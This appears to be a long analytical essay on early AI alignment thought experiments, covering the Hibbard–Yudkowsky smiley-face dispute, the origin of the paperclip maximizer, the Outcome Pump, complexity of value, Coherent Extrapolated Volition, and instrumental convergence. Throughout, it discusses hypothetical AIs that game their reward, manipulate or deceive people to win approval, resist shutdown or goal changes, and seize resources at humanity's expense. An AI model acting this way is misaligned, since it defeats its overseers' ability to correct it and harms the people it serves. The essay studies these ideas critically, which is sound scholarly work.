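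An ordinary preference for simple rules might well do harm with these 15 items. The rule "a round shape with an upturned curve in it" separates the smiles from the dogs, cats, boats and car, and it is simpler than any rule that mentions living human beings, but it also counts the smileys as smiles. Hibbard answered that even a basic neural network can learn to distinguish smiley-faces from human faces. He was right, because a few smileys marked negative in the training set would be enough. But somebody has to think of the smileys first, then of mannequins and whatever else a superintelligence might be able to make. Hibbard's 2004 proposal tried to avoid this problem by letting people go on correcting the machine.

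### Can the machine learn the human consensus?

The 2004 design has two sets of learning processes. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and its reward is agreement from the humans it currently recognises. The second learns how to behave, and its reward is human happiness as the first set recognises it. Nothing is hard-wired, so what the machine recognises as happiness can change as the world does.

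Hibbard explained on 15 June why he expected this to work. People constantly rely on one another to classify things in roughly the same way, which is how they know what others mean. Some cases are ambiguous, but hardly anybody thinks a molecular smiley-face is a human being. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with their classifications.

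This deals with the 18 objects fairly well. The machine doesn't need to extrapolate from dogs and boats when it encounters its first smiley, because people can tell it that the smiley is not a smiling human, and the recogniser then adjusts. Yudkowsky was too quick to conclude that there was no relevant difference between this and a hard-wired recogniser.

He countered that the machine would also have to learn to recognize when people agree with it, just as it learned to recognize a smile, and that it might count tiny molecular speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. The smiley-face problem would then recur in the machine's test for agreement. If the designers added a third process to check that the agreement was genuine, the same problem could presumably arise there too.

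The speakers are less of a threat than they seem, because in Hibbard's design the approval has to come from the humans whom the machine currently recognises. If it starts with real people, they will say that a speaker is not a person, and the speaker will get no vote. The design fails only if the machine recognises some speakers as human before anyone objects. Those speakers can then vote to admit more, and eventually they outnumber the people.

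Whether the machine would try to bring this about depends on how it evaluates its plans. If it judges them by its present idea of happiness, it has no reason to pack the electorate, since the people it cares about would be no happier. But if it is trying to maximize its future reward, under whatever idea of happiness it has by then, it would do very well to fill the electorate with speakers that approve of something easy to produce. Yudkowsky described this outcome in *Magical Categories*, where the AI mass-produces things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. Hibbard's description of the two processes doesn't make clear which kind of machine he meant.

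Much of the rest of the exchange was about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which behaviour to repeat. Hibbard thought that brains, evolution and even science all work this way. Yudkowsky doubted that it was enough to produce intelligence. Hibbard replied that a machine without intelligence would be no threat, so Yudkowsky had no reason to worry about its friendliness. This reply does little to help Hibbard's case, because Yudkowsky could grant for the sake of argument that reinforcement learning produces intelligence and then ask what the intelligent machine would do.

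Hibbard also suggested a fairer test. He invited Yudkowsky to assume a superintelligence that recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human does. It treats death as the worst possible unhappiness, so it gains nothing by killing miserable people. It also gives unhappiness more weight than happiness and learns what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky called this rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic and declined to go into it. He missed an opportunity to explain what such a machine would get wrong, since the smiley-face objection no longer applied to it.

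### "Magical Categories" and its readers

Yudkowsky made the argument public in August 2008 in *Magical Categories*, where he accused Hibbard of two errors. The first was underestimating how complicated a concept is when people have shaped it around what they value. Hibbard found it obvious that a molecular smiley is not a smile, but Yudkowsky thought this was obvious to Hibbard only because Hibbard knew what he wanted the AI to do. Someone sorting paintings might say just as confidently that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. The second error was assuming that a superintelligence would find the same classifications foolish that Hibbard did, when it would be searching for plans that suited its own goals.

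In his best example, we train an AI on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, then ask it whether doctors may switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage who was still breathing. No ancient Greek was ever in her condition, so the people who labelled the pictures would never have needed to consider such a case, and their labels contain no information about what they would have thought of it. This is also a problem for Hibbard's consensus, because new technology keeps producing cases on which people have not yet formed a consensus for a machine to learn.

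Some readers who accepted the general point disliked the example. One called the galaxy of smiley-faces among the "stupidest possible examples" and said he understood Hibbard's indignation. He suggested instead an AI that makes everyone profoundly content by drugging the water supply. Another expected a superintelligence to tell happy humans from unhappy ones easily, and was more worried that it would fill the universe with smiling humans, even genuinely happy ones.

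The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave the most substantial reply. He agreed that building a machine to maximise happy faces was a bad idea. But he thought that intelligence requires forming deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligence would not mistake happy faces for happy people and fill the world with faces. "It's not that stupid," he wrote. He blamed the tank failure on a small, biased set of photographs. He thought a machine that had taken in vast amounts of information from many sources would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, and he suspected that it wouldn't be very hard for designers to open up its "brain", find those models and make them its goals.

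Yudkowsky answered that if a superintelligence could tell smiles from happiness, that would count against Hibbard's 2001 proposal, because the machine would be rewarded for smiles and would keep pursuing them. He also doubted that a machine would form the concept that people need. To manipulate humans, it would learn what makes them say yes, which includes bribery, deception and cocaine. It would have no reason to work out what people would approve of if they knew all the facts and had plenty of time to think, because nobody it dealt with would ever be in that position.

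Legg replied that people express their morals all the time, in politics, soap operas and conversations about a friend's break-up, and that a machine that didn't understand those morals couldn't explain much of human behaviour. He claimed this only for present-day morality, and added that a machine could model human ethics well without adopting it as a goal. Yudkowsky did not deny that the machine would predict people well. By the end, they disagreed mainly about how far such a model is from the one the designers want, and how hard it would be to turn it into a goal. Sixteen years later, commenters under the post were still arguing about whether language models had refuted it, since these models can explain why a molecular smiley isn't a happy person.

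### Hibbard's admission

By September 2012, Hibbard had refined the goal from happiness to "long-term life satisfaction". That month he published a short note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, acknowledging that an AI with this goal would get the most reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy.

Suppose a man wants to write a great novel but has no talent. The machine can spend years teaching him, or it can alter his brain so that he is content to watch television. Both would satisfy him, but altering his brain is faster and more reliable. Neither a perfect recogniser nor anything in the stronger scenario that Hibbard put to Yudkowsky in 2006 would prevent this, because the man is alive and human, and his satisfaction lasts.

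Hibbard described this as an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey had identified, and he referred readers to his newer proposal. He did not credit Yudkowsky and still regarded the claim about smiley-faces as an error, though one that his own admission had made moot.

But in 2003 Yudkowsky had raised two objections in a single sentence, one about the mannequins and one about the drug, which satisfies a machine's definition of happiness by changing people instead of replacing them. Hibbard had dismissed both when he wrote about his wife's voice. His 2012 note comes close to conceding the objection about the drug, although a definition based on long-term satisfaction would require something more lasting than a dose of euphoria. He had good reason to keep treating the smileys as a separate matter. A machine that recognises people accurately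 enough will not mistake a mannequin or a smiley for a person, but accurate recognition does not rule out the contented man in front of the television, who is a person and, by the definition the machine's designers gave it, a satisfied one.

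## Who first wrote about the paperclip maximizer, and what was it meant to show?

The earliest known mention of an AI that makes paperclips is in an email Eliezer Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003, about two and a half months before he used the mannequins to argue against Hibbard. Nick Bostrom's "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which he presented that summer, contains the earliest known description of the case in its familiar form. Neither credited the other, and they used the paperclips in different arguments.

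### An email and a conference paper

Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips only in passing. He wrote that he would be less disturbed if hostile AIs had "any of those qualities" apart from "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Evidently someone had suggested that such a machine would have admirable qualities, and Yudkowsky was denying it. He didn't explain how an AI would come to want paperclips, or present the example as new. The most detailed history of the example is a forum comment whose author had an AI system do the research. According to that comment, Yudkowsky also cited AIXI-tl in the same discussion. AIXI-tl is Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximizes reward within limits on computing time and program length. Yudkowsky thought it would be extremely effective and permanently hostile without being conscious.

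Fifteen years later, on the writer Sam Harris's podcast, Yudkowsky described what had prompted the example. In MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), he recalled somebody asking what right people have to constrain minds smarter than themselves, since those minds would surely create something worthwhile. Yudkowsky sympathised with the sentiment but thought it was factually wrong. He expected that a random AI made much more powerful would have a "randomly rolled utility function", which tiny paperclip-shaped molecules might happen to satisfy best. The email of March 2003 mentions neither the molecules nor the random goal, but it reads like a reply to someone who expected to admire the machines that replaced us, so his account of what prompted it is believable.

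Yudkowsky had once held a similar view. In a December 2004 email to SL4, he admitted that he had been wrong about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. He partly blamed his parents and others who kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and arguing against it had led him to expect the same connection in AIs. In 2018 he still believed that making people smarter can change what they value. The paperclip maximizer was an example of a different kind of mind, so someone can accept it and still think that intelligence tends to make people better.

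Bostrom argued against imagining a superintelligence as a very clever human. He listed several ways it would differ from earlier inventions, one of which was that it need not have humanlike motives. His first example was reassuring: people are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its supergoal and no wish to liberate itself. He then said that it could equally have a "completely arbitrary" goal, such as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. People who expect machines to rebel against slavery and people who expect them to grow wise and kind both assume that machines will develop as humans do.

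Here the paperclips illustrate a claim about what kinds of mind are possible, which doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake. Three sections later, Bostrom considers how a superintelligence might end up without "the supergoal of philanthropy". Its creators might build it to serve only themselves, or well-meaning programmers might get its goal system wrong. He returns to paperclips as a possible result of that error.

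The second use needs more evidence than the first. Even if a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is possible, people trying to build a philanthropic one might be very unlikely to produce it by accident. Bostrom did not describe the mistake, so his sentence covers both a programmer who enters the wrong goal and a system that ends up with a goal nobody entered. Yudkowsky later said that he had meant something like the latter.

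Bostrom also recommended building superintelligence with a definite top goal, because it would keep that goal and so a friendly one would stay friendly. This advice fits awkwardly with the paperclip example, since a machine given the wrong goal by mistake would keep it just as firmly. His recommendation makes sense only if designers are more likely to get the goal right at the start than to correct it later.

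Even so, he favoured building superintelligence, "with great care", as soon as possible. He thought people would probably have to face its risks sooner or later, and a superintelligence that arrived before advanced nanotechnology might protect them from nanotechnology's risks too. This argument is weaker if waiting would give researchers time to make superintelligence safer.

### False utopias and real intentions

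Immediately after the paperclip example, Bostrom described a subtler failure that later discussions usually leave out. A superintelligence might create a world that "we might now judge as desirable" but that turns out to be a "false utopia", in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. He didn't give an example. Suppose people ask for a world without grief, and the machine alters everyone so that they never become attached to anyone else. The people who asked might have liked the idea of this beforehand, and nobody grieves any more. But they have lost love and friendship, along with the feelings that would make them want either back.

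Designers who want to know whether they have specified a good goal could rule out the paperclip world by asking people whether they would like to live in it. A false utopia is harder to rule out, because people might say yes.

In an earlier passage, Bostrom suggested that people would not always need to define a superintelligence's goal in detail. They could ask it to help determine "the real intention of our request", which would reduce the danger from bad wording or confusion about what they wanted. They could also ask it to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. Bostrom did not connect this suggestion with false utopias, but it would help people avoid them, because people approve of a false utopia only until they understand it properly. It would also have helped the father in "The Monkey's Paw", who would never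 have accepted £200 in exchange for his son's life.

This works only if the machine's goal is already to help. In the next section of his paper, Bostrom similarly warned that being able to leave decisions to a superintelligence would not make its top goal any less important. He thought designers could let the machine work out many of the details, but would first have to make it care about the right things. He therefore did not think every superintelligence would take requests as literally as the monkey's paw does.

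### Who thought of it first?

Yudkowsky's email predates Bostrom's presentation by about four and a half months. According to the forum comment, which cites a library catalogue entry for the proceedings, the conference took place in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August 2003. The paper is missing from an archived copy of Bostrom's home page from 29 July but present in one from 5 August. The conference and home page dates both rest on that comment. The conference date is plausible because InterSymp announced its thirteenth conference for 30 July to 4 August 2001 in the same town, and Bostrom's was the fifteenth.

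But conference organisers often ask for papers months in advance, so Bostrom could have written about paperclips before 11 March. In his references, he dated Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* to 2003, although the Singularity Institute had released it in 2001. This is slight evidence that he was still working on the references in 2003, but it doesn't show when he wrote the passages about paperclips.

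Yudkowsky has claimed the idea only tentatively. When Harris asked whether it came from Bostrom, he answered, "As far as I know, it's me," and then, "It could still be Bostrom." In the MIRI transcript he explained that somebody had searched a mailing-list archive for him. He said that if the idea originated on that list, he was the first to say "paperclips", but the search could not establish whether it had originated there.

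He evidently remembered an earlier message. In February 2023, according to the forum comment, he offered $200 to anyone who could find the email in which he first described losing control of an AI's utility function and ending up with tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. The March 2003 email doesn't match this description. He may have been thinking of a lost message, or he may have confused the March 2003 email with ideas he had later. The AI system that did the research for the comment reportedly found no earlier mention in the Extropians archive or among 21,302 messages on SL4. The first discussion it found on SL4 was from June 2004, when people already treated the example as familiar. It found no sign that anyone had earned the reward.

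This is fairly good evidence that no earlier message survives in those archives, but it isn't conclusive. The Extropians archive has about 130,000 messages, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, and a search for "paperclip" would miss one that described the molecules in other words. The archive does cover the years that matter most. The programmer Wei Dai, who hosts a copy, said in a comment on *AI Risk & Opportunity* that it came from a collection for 1998 to 2003 and also contained messages from 1996 and 1997. But the idea may well have come up in a private email or a conversation, which neither archive would include.

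The revision history of the Alignment Forum's wiki page *Paperclip maximizer* shows that editors first credited the idea to Bostrom's paper, then to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom "circa 2003", and then to Yudkowsky's posting on the Extropians list. The revisions give no evidence for the conversations, but the two men had been discussing related questions in public for years.

In March 1999 Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in an Extropians thread about Yudkowsky's plans for an AI. One member doubted that a "Power", meaning a superintelligence, would care about something as mundane as its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied that if it would gain even a little from having our atoms, it might kill everyone, and that only people's foresight in giving it good ethics would prevent this. In the same thread Yudkowsky called our treatment by the Powers a "fifty-fifty coinflip". Bostrom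 had therefore explained why a machine with no hostility towards people might kill them four years before he used the paperclip example. That example added a goal that was too obviously pointless to be mistaken for superior wisdom.

Bostrom cited Yudkowsky twice in the 2003 paper but credited nobody for the paperclips. One citation was for an experiment in which Yudkowsky, playing an AI confined to a computer, persuaded people over text chat to let him out. Bostrom would probably have cited him for the paperclips too if he had knowingly borrowed them from him, unless he thought such a brief illustration didn't need a source. He may also have heard the idea somewhere and forgotten where.

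Yudkowsky wrote the earliest surviving mention of the paperclip example and Bostrom the earliest surviving description, but nobody has shown who thought of it first. It seems more likely that one of them got it from the other, or both from a third person, than that they thought of it independently, because it would be quite a coincidence for two members of the same small circle to choose the same object within a few months. Independent invention is still possible, since a paperclip is an obvious thing to think of at a desk. The two men also used the example to make different points, but people often adapt a borrowed example to a new purpose.

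### Why paperclips?

Neither man explained his choice in 2003. The usual explanation, that paperclips seem harmless and arouse little emotion, comes from later accounts such as LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*. Such a dull goal makes it easier to see that the disaster comes from the unlimited pursuit of the goal and from everything the goal leaves out. If the AI's goal were to win wars, readers might blame the goal's violence. If its goal were to eliminate cancer, it could succeed by vaporising every human being, but readers might approve of the goal and suggest better wording. Hardly anybody feels strongly enough about paperclips to react in either way.

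Nobody values paperclips for their own sake, also. People want them for holding paper together and would have little use for them in a world without paper. In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky described them as standing for something "worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". He accepted that a future mind might value things that we don't understand but would admire if we did. Paperclips are not like that, because we already understand them and they are still pointless. The Riemann hypothesis would have been a worse choice for his argument, since somebody who trusted smarter minds could reply that a solar system devoted to mathematics is a fine legacy for humanity.

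The goal is also easy to write as a formula. An entry by Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, counts the paperclips and the number of seconds that each one lasts:

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Here n is the number of paperclips that ever exist, and tᵢ is how long paperclip i lasts. A thousand paperclips lasting ten years each total 10,000 paperclip-years, while ten lasting 2,000 years each total 20,000, so the machine would prefer the ten. However many paperclips it has made, one more always adds to the total. It does not have to find the best possible plan, but it always prefers the plan with the highest expected total among those it has considered. People don't appear in the formula, so they influence the machine's choices only when they affect the supply of paperclips.

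Even a goal this simple can be defined in ways that lead to different behavior. In the LessWrong Wiki version, the AI maximizes the number of paperclips in its own collection, so while it is still weak, it might earn money and buy some. Under Yudkowsky's formula, buying a paperclip usually achieves nothing, because the paperclip already exists. A superintelligence would have reason to use up the Earth under either definition.

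Companies really do make paperclips, so the example misleads many readers into imagining a factory owner giving a careless order. Partly for this reason, some writers now prefer the name "squiggle maximizer".

Other people find it hard to believe that anything so intelligent would spend its time on paperclips. Yudkowsky answered them in the MIRI transcript by imagining a being from another dimension that offers our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip we make. We would soon become very good at making them. We would still grow food, research better ways of making paperclips, and defend ourselves if aliens attacked, because we couldn't make many paperclips otherwise. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as effective, since it would need to answer the same question about which actions lead to the most paperclips.

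This is a good argument that an agent can pursue a pointless goal competently. It is a weaker argument that a machine could become that intelligent while caring only about paperclips, because the civilisation in the example had developed its farming, science and defences for other reasons, long before anyone offered to pay for paperclips.

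## How were the examples turned into general arguments about human values?

Between 2004 and 2014, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a few others argued that obvious fixes for the smiley-face and paperclip cases, such as a better smile detector or a limit on the number of paperclips, would keep failing. Single cases could not establish this, so they made general claims about how much information human values contain and what a capable machine would do with a goal that left some of it out.

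### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is about trying to repair a wish. It describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine and resets time unless the result its user specified occurs. The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each result. If he tosses a fair coin and sets a 99 per cent chance of a reset for heads and a 1 per cent chance for tails, heads is kept one time in a hundred and tails 99 times in a hundred, so the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The Pump has no mind and only makes some futures more likely than others.

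Suppose your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't go in after her. The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, but it can match patterns. You show it her photograph and make a reset less likely the farther her body gets from the centre of the building. You hope a fire engine will arrive. Instead, the gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, quickly moving it away from the centre.

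The Pump has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button. Every wish automatically makes a reset almost certain in any future where the user presses the button, which should exclude futures the user would hate. But the safeguard fails when a burning beam kills the user before they can press it, because pressing the button is only a proxy for regret.

If you forbid explosions, the walls could crumble until there is no building for her to be inside. If you forbid that too, the fire could burn itself out, after which a rescue worker would bring out her body. Requiring that she be alive doesn't settle which injuries are acceptable. Yudkowsky asks whether it is worth getting her out if a beam has crushed her foot, or if it has crushed everything except her head and a team is waiting outside to freeze it. Each answer depends on something else you care about, and he concludes that no wish is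 safe unless it contains the whole of human morality. A neighbour who ran in to help would need none of these conditions, because he would never think of blowing up the building.

This conclusion is too strong even for the Pump, which multiplies each future's original probability by its chance of escaping a reset, rather than searching for the most extreme way to grant a wish. Suppose an ordinary rescue had a 1 in 100 chance of happening and the explosion 1 in a million. If both are equally likely to escape a reset under your wish, the rescue remains 10,000 times likelier. The explosion becomes the likelier outcome only if the extra distance makes it more than 10,000 times better at escaping resets, which can happen when you ask for as much distance as possible. A modest wish would usually come true in an ordinary way. The example works better as a warning about machines that search for the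 plan with the highest score, because that kind of search gives ordinary plans no advantage.

### How much is there to specify?

Yudkowsky explained why the patches failed with the complexity of value, the claim that nobody can compress what humans care about into a simple rule. *Complexity of value*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and other technical subjects, supports the claim with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, knowledge, beauty, love, fairness, freedom, adventure and a good reputation.

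Shortening the list of human values, for instance by saying that people want freedom only because it makes them happy, can leave out something they value. A weak machine built to maximize only happiness might give people more freedom. A powerful one could manufacture brains and set them all to maximum happiness without giving anyone freedom. People who object to that outcome must value something besides happiness.

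In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) applied the same test to serious moral theories. They imagined an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years, ask us for a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them literally throughout the universe forever. If we tell it to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each reliving the same blissful moment. If we tell it to minimize human suffering, it painlessly kills everybody. If we tell it to satisfy people's desires, it may rewire us all to want only to lie quietly on the ground. A committed utilitarian could answer that our dislike of the blissful minds is a prejudice. Muehlhauser and Helm offered these cases to prompt intuitions and did not claim to have refuted the theories, but few people who knew these outcomes would choose any of the three for the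 genie to enforce.

Complexity of value gives a reason to think that a decent AI would be hard to build, which the orthogonality thesis does not. If everything people valued fit on a page of code, programmers could write that code, and building a decent AI might be easy even if a paperclip maximizer were also possible.

Arbital also offers a counting argument. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and fewer than 1 in 1,024 have one of even 990 bytes. The true fraction is far smaller. There are 256^1000 strings of 1,000 bytes but only 256^990 of 990 bytes, so at most about

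1 in 256^10, or roughly 1 in 10^24,

could have a description of that length. But this is a fact about strings picked at random, and nobody picked human values at random. Natural selection and culture produced them, and a simple process can produce something that looks very complicated. Frankena's list is better evidence, and so is the failure of philosophers to agree on a simple principle after more than two thousand years of trying.

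### Leaving out boredom

In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a machine that got 95 per cent of a long specification right would not produce 95 per cent of the value. He imagined a mind with almost every human value except boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. He later compared this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted. The philosopher John Danaher quoted the comparison in a 2014 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

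Whether value is this fragile depends on how its parts combine. Suppose there are ten parts, each scoring 0 or 1. If the worth of a future is their sum, a future that lacks one part still scores 9 out of 10. If it is their product, the same future scores 0. Consciousness seems to work like multiplication, since a universe full of art and conversation is presumably worth nothing if nobody experiences it. Boredom is a less clear case, because some people would think an endlessly repeated joy was worth a good deal, though less than a varied life. A phone number with one wrong digit fails completely, so comparing value to a phone number assumes the point that Yudkowsky needed to prove.

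However, leaving out one part of human values can do a lot of harm even when total value is the sum of its parts. A machine that gives no weight to novelty will give up all existing novelty for a tiny gain in anything it does count.

Wei Dai agreed that values are complex but doubted that a future built on them must be complex too. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, he described an alien with all the values of a typical human plus an overwhelming wish to fill the universe with "orgasmium" (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible). As long as the alien can't do this, it lives much as we do. If it passes its values to a superintelligence, the future becomes very simple, even though those values are at least as complex as ours.

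Dai thought we might resemble the alien more than we realise. A person who owned a galaxy would want more food and friends than a person who owned a house, but not billions of times more. If only a few of our desires keep growing with our resources, a superintelligence with just those few might give us almost everything we want, and programmers might be able to write them down by hand. He pointed out that this argument assumes our values add up. If the pleasure in a galaxy is worth something only when it is varied, leaving out variety would still ruin the result. He also didn't know which of our desires grow this way, and a project that picked the wrong ones could end up with Yudkowsky's endlessly repeated experience.

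### Do programmers have to write the values down?

Arbital compares defining worthwhile happiness by hand with writing a rule that recognises pictures of cats. Nobody managed to write a good rule, but machines learned to recognise cats from examples. Perhaps they could learn human values in a similar way.

The complexity of value thesis allows for this. As Arbital defines it, the thesis applies to an AI that must be complete without looking at humans any further, so it counts against writing values down and, if anything, in favour of learning them. Yudkowsky drew the same conclusion in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), where he described the problem as solvable, though not simply, and recommended detailed learning from human values.

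Yudkowsky still worried, as he had in his dispute with Hibbard, that the training examples may not settle the cases that matter. If a full description of what we want takes 1,000 bytes and the training data determine only 950 of them, a wrong guess about the other 50 could be disastrous, provided that value is fragile and the machine guesses. A machine that detected the gap could ask someone instead. The dispute has since resumed because of language models.

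One commenter on the Arbital article questioned whether complexity matters much in practice. Even if every human wanted only as much diamond as possible, he argued, we would still be unwise to commit ourselves irrevocably to a definition of diamond. The reply was that modest requests might also be hard to state. Someone who wants an AI to paint all the cars pink also has to prevent it from filling galaxies with pink cars. As with Wiener's machines, much depends on whether people can correct a mistake in time.

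### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Three years before the Outcome Pump, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way to avoid listing values at all in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He criticised people who wanted to give an AI ten commandments or a few great moral principles. He imagined that human motivation had 245 components. Even if programmers copied the first ten perfectly, the AI would ignore the other 235 and might, for example, protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. He also complained that none of the proposals he had seen included an escape clause in case the principles were wrong.

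Yudkowsky's alternative begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision, but he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this better-informed wish Fred's *volition*. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together.

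An AI built on this plan would study people's minds and predict how their wishes would develop under those conditions, including through contact with one another. It would then act on the wishes that agreed. Yudkowsky wanted it to discount wishes that it couldn't predict reliably, that contradicted themselves, or that the present-day person would find incomprehensible. It would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If human wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI was supposed to shut down safely.

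Under the plan, the AI's first task is to work out what humanity would want an AI to do. The plan allows for the answer to be that the whole scheme should be replaced or switched off.

The programmers would not need to know what people value, but they would still have to define the process of extrapolation. Yudkowsky joked that somebody could call a process extrapolation even if it pictured Fred as a potted plant and decoded the waving of his leaves. A mistake in the definition could be as damaging as a mistake in a list of values. Nobody has written such a definition, though it might be easier to get right than a list because it doesn't need a separate entry for liberty, friendship and everything else people value.

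Our wishes also might not converge. Two people who knew everything might still disagree about how much liberty to give up for safety, which would leave the AI with little to act on. The plan also lets an improved version of Fred overrule the real one. Yudkowsky thought that in ordinary life, others should accept Fred's decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because humans are bad at predicting what others would want and too willing to interfere with people for their own good. He thought "different precautions apply" to a machine, but Fred might reasonably want the same protection from a machine as from other people.

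Yudkowsky was open that the proposal was unfinished, saying that he might scrap it in 2005 and that parts of the essay had become obsolete within two days. He also thought that deciding what the AI should want was easier than making it keep any chosen goal without wiping people out. One of his examples of the harder problem was an AI that is trained to make humans smile and instead covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Two years later, he put the smiley faces into the draft that Hibbard objected to.

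### What would a machine do with the wrong goal?

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a general reason to expect a machine with an incomplete goal to be worse than disappointing. He argued that a chess-playing robot will resist being switched off unless its designers take special precautions, because it cannot win games while it is off. Like Bostrom's paperclip machine, it will also try to stop people from changing its goal. And it will try to get more computers and energy, which would help it play better. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

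In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, without having a drive to do it. He restated the underlying idea as the instrumental convergence thesis and paired it with the orthogonality thesis. The paperclip story had combined the two ideas, and separating them allowed a critic to accept one and reject the other.

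To defend orthogonality, Bostrom borrowed a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit who cares about his future like anyone else, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. But the man could be brilliant at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays, and Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean only this kind of skill. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly yet lack whatever is needed to understand them.

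Bostrom allowed some exceptions to orthogonality. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that orthogonality concerns what is logically possible and doesn't imply that people could easily give a machine any goal they liked. He thought an AI that counts the grains of sand on a beach would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. This engineering claim is plausible if programmers write goals by hand, but orthogonality alone doesn't support it.

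For instrumental convergence, Bostrom described five intermediate aims that would help with a wide range of goals, and admitted exceptions to them. Applied to paperclips, they look like this:

| Intermediate aim | How it helps to make paperclips | When it might not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The machine can go on making them | It has exact copies that will carry on without it |
| Keeping the same goal | A machine that came to want staples would stop making them | Others will deal with it only if it adopts a new goal, such as keeping promises |
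| Greater intelligence | It makes better plans | It can already get reliable expert advice |
| Better technology | It gets more paperclips from the same metal | The technology costs more to develop than it saves |
| More resources | It has more metal and energy | Rivals have already taken what is available |

These exceptions matter because something can be useful for a goal without being worth the risks or sacrifices needed to get it. For example, almost everyone could use more money, but few people rob banks. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges later arguments that rely on instrumental convergence in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. For a catastrophe to follow, the machine must pursue resources so strongly that it takes what people need, and people must be unable to deter it.

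Bostrom's most worrying case is therefore a superintelligence with no serious rivals. It could send out a single probe that built copies of itself from whatever it found, so one launch would eventually secure a large part of the universe. Even a machine that cared only about the Earth could use those resources to defend the Earth or to calculate how to run it better. The argument is strong if its assumptions hold, but it assumes a lot about technology and about how far ahead one machine would get.

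### "Make us smile"

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these claims together at book length. In Danaher's article for IEET, the main argument adds two premises to orthogonality and instrumental convergence: the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over all other intelligences, and humans are made of resources and depend on them. If all four premises are true, the first superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence.

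The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines, and that being clever is not the same as wanting something. Katja Grace quoted him in *Superintelligence 12* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Pinker's second point is close to the orthogonality thesis, so he agreed with Bostrom more than he seemed to. He left out instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine can have reason to take over even if it has no wish to dominate. But he was right that a machine needs some lasting goal before it has reason to gather anything.

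Another objection is that careful programmers would choose a safe goal. Bostrom replied with the idea of *perverse instantiation*, in which an AI satisfies its stated goal in a way that violates the intention behind it. If the goal is "make us smile", the AI paralyses our facial muscles into permanent smiles. If programmers forbid it to interfere directly with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to "make us happy", it puts electrodes in our pleasure centres. Bostrom expected the AI to understand that we meant something else, but to pursue only the goal it was given.

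These patches fail in much the same way as the patches to the wish about the burning building. However, the Outcome Pump was mindless, whereas this AI searches for efficient plans, and paralysing a face may produce a smile more reliably than telling jokes. Danaher noted that critics such as Richard Loosemore think the argument assumes one particular style of AI, which programmers need not build. The objection is fair, because "make us smile" is an English phrase that somebody would have to turn into a goal before a machine could pursue it literally.

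### Exactly one million paperclips

Bostrom used the term *infrastructure profusion* for a failure in which an AI turns much of the accessible universe into equipment for reaching its goal. A paperclip maximizer does this because it can always use more factories. Bostrom argued that asking for exactly one million paperclips would not solve the problem, because a sensible AI would never be completely certain that it had succeeded.

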